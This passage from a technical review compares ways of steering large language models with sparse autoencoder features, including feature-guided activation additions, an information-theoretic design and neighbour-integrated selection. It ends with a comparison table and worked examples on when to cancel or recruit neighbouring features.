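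Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, use the same map but choose y* from example texts. They subtract the average feature activations on undesired texts from those on desired texts, drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens or strongest at the start of the text, and keep the largest positive and negative differences.

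The choice of undesired texts determines whether steering moves towards or away from a neighbouring feature. If the desired texts are about tea and the undesired texts are about coffee, coffee features get negative targets, so steering moves away from them. If the undesired texts are about cars, a feature for hot drinks may get a positive target along with the tea features, in which case steering moves towards it too.

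On the same nine topics, this raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.35 to 0.40 in Gemma 2 9B. It was the best method on eight topics in the smaller model, but on only four in the larger one. The ratings cover topic and coherence, so they don't show whether the method also affected similar features. The method also didn't prevent the damage from strong steering. With every method, the model's predictions of ordinary text began to worsen clearly at a strength of about 40.

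### Matching a pattern of active features

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, calculates the push without generating any steered text. The calculation uses the autoencoder's weights and each feature's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active, in two collections of text. One represents the model's current behaviour and the other the desired behaviour. The push is meant to bring the firing rates of the first close to those of the second, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of rates are identical.

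For a small push v, the method predicts that feature i's firing rate $p_i$ changes in proportion to $p_i(1 - p_i)(w_i \cdot v)$. The encoder direction $w_i$ appears here, so the prediction includes the cross-readings between features. If the push adds amounts a of the decoder directions, the divergence becomes a quadratic function with an exact solution:

$$J(a) \approx J(0) + s^\top a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^\top Q\, a \qquad\qquad a = -Q^{-1} s$$

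The vector s holds the slope for each feature, and the matrix Q describes how the features' effects combine. The method adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that would reduce the divergence most, and then recalculates all the amounts.

Close features can make this calculation unstable, because solving for the amounts may involve dividing by a number close to zero, as it does for dual directions. Morise therefore limits how far each new feature may move the firing rates from those of general text, and skips any feature that exceeds the limit. This prevents extreme pushes, but it may also exclude the neighbour whose effect should be cancelled.

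In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote questions about a topic while being steered towards one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. A language model then classified each question. The new method did better than an existing feature-selection method on every kind except questions about scope. With writing quality held to a minimum standard, 85% of the questions that the new method steered towards evidence were of that kind, compared with 49% for the existing method. For scope, the figures were 50% and 73%.

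The judge had to choose one of seven related kinds, so steering that also promoted another kind would often have scored worse. This makes the test more relevant to selectivity than ratings of a single topic. But Morise doesn't report how similar the directions for the seven kinds are.

Morise also checked whether the effect lasts through later layers. After a single push at layer 16, the firing rates at layers 20 to 31 moved towards the target as the push grew, then away from it once the push became too strong. The best strength was similar at every layer. The push had little effect on the next token, so the method has to apply it at every step.

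### Adding neighbours on purpose

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* includes similar features in the steering, treating them as parts of one concept split across several features. Its method goes down a ranking of features based on their activations and, for each high-ranking feature, adds a fixed number of nearest neighbours by cosine similarity from a larger pool of candidates. It multiplies each neighbour's steering strength by that neighbour's similarity to the closest high-ranking feature.

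The paper tested this with four rankings on three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory, changing the sentiment of a text, and removing toxic language. The largest improvement was on toxic language in Llama 2 7B, where one ranking's success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. In Gemma 2 2B, most gains were below one percentage point. Fluency stayed about the same.

The neighbours seem to matter. In one comparison on toxic language in Gemma 2 2B, the original ranking had a success rate of 68.6%. Using only the high-ranking features gave 65.6%, adding random features from the pool gave 67.0%, and adding neighbours gave 70.2%. Adding too many neighbours reduced the benefit.

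However, many of these neighbours aren't very close. A feature for strong anger had a neighbour for profanity with a cosine similarity of only 0.20, and a feature for differing views in relationships had one for programming errors at 0.44. Selecting neighbours by cosine similarity therefore finds some parts of a split concept but also includes unrelated features. The paper didn't measure side effects on other concepts, and a method that deliberately steers neighbouring features as well could easily increase them.

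### Comparison

| Method | Needed in advance | Cost | Side effects on close features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual coordinates | Example texts for every trait | Low; no training | Measured for pairs of traits with similarities up to 0.87 | Interference roughly halved in Llama 2; mixed in Qwen3 |
| ORBIT | Example texts for every trait | No training; a rotation at two points in every layer | Not measured for unsteered traits | Average rating for two traits 4.03, against 2.50 for addition |
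| SAE-Targeted Steering | Dictionary, map of effects, target feature | 50,000 measurements for each layer, then cheap | Used to build the map, but not reported for the final vectors | Score of 0.36, against 0.13 for decoder steering |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | Dictionary, the same map, example texts | Same map, plus a search for how many features to keep | Not measured | Score of 0.47, against 0.37 for SAE-Targeted Steering |
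| Information-theoretic design | Dictionary and two collections of text | One calculation; no steered text | Indirectly, through seven related kinds of question | Better than an existing method for six of seven kinds |
| Neighbour-integrated selection | Dictionary, example texts and a ranking | A search for similar features | Not measured | Usually better, by up to 4.5 points |

The measurements for the effect map take by far the most compute. If every vector gets the 896 texts of 32 tokens that the paper describes, the model has to generate about 1.4 billion tokens for one layer.

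### When to cancel and when to recruit

The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to change and why the directions are close. In the earlier example of green and black tea, the two directions share a general tea part. The table gives the contents of three possible pushes, all of length one:

| Push | General tea | Green variety | Black variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green tea plus black tea | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
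| Green tea alone | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Green tea with black tea cancelled | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.60 |

Recruiting neighbours is the right way to make the model talk about tea in general, because what the features share adds up while what is specific to each variety is diluted. Changing the model's output from black tea to green tea calls for cancelling instead. If the autoencoder split one concept arbitrarily into several features, recruiting is the only useful option.

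To cancel a neighbour, a researcher should use measured effects rather than the cosine similarity. Suppose tea and coffee have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but later layers separate them enough that steering either one changes the other only 0.38 times as much as steering the other directly. Subtracting 0.38 units of coffee for each unit of tea leaves the coffee reading unchanged and keeps 86% of the effect on tea. Subtracting 0.8 units, as the cosine similarity would suggest, lowers coffee by 0.6 for every unit that tea rises, which is a larger side effect than with no correction.

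Measured effects also show when cancelling isn't worthwhile. If each push changes the other concept 95% as much as its own, the corrected push keeps only about 10% of its effect on tea, so it has to be about ten times as strong to make up the loss. The correction then depends on small differences between the measurements, which may no longer apply to such a strong push.
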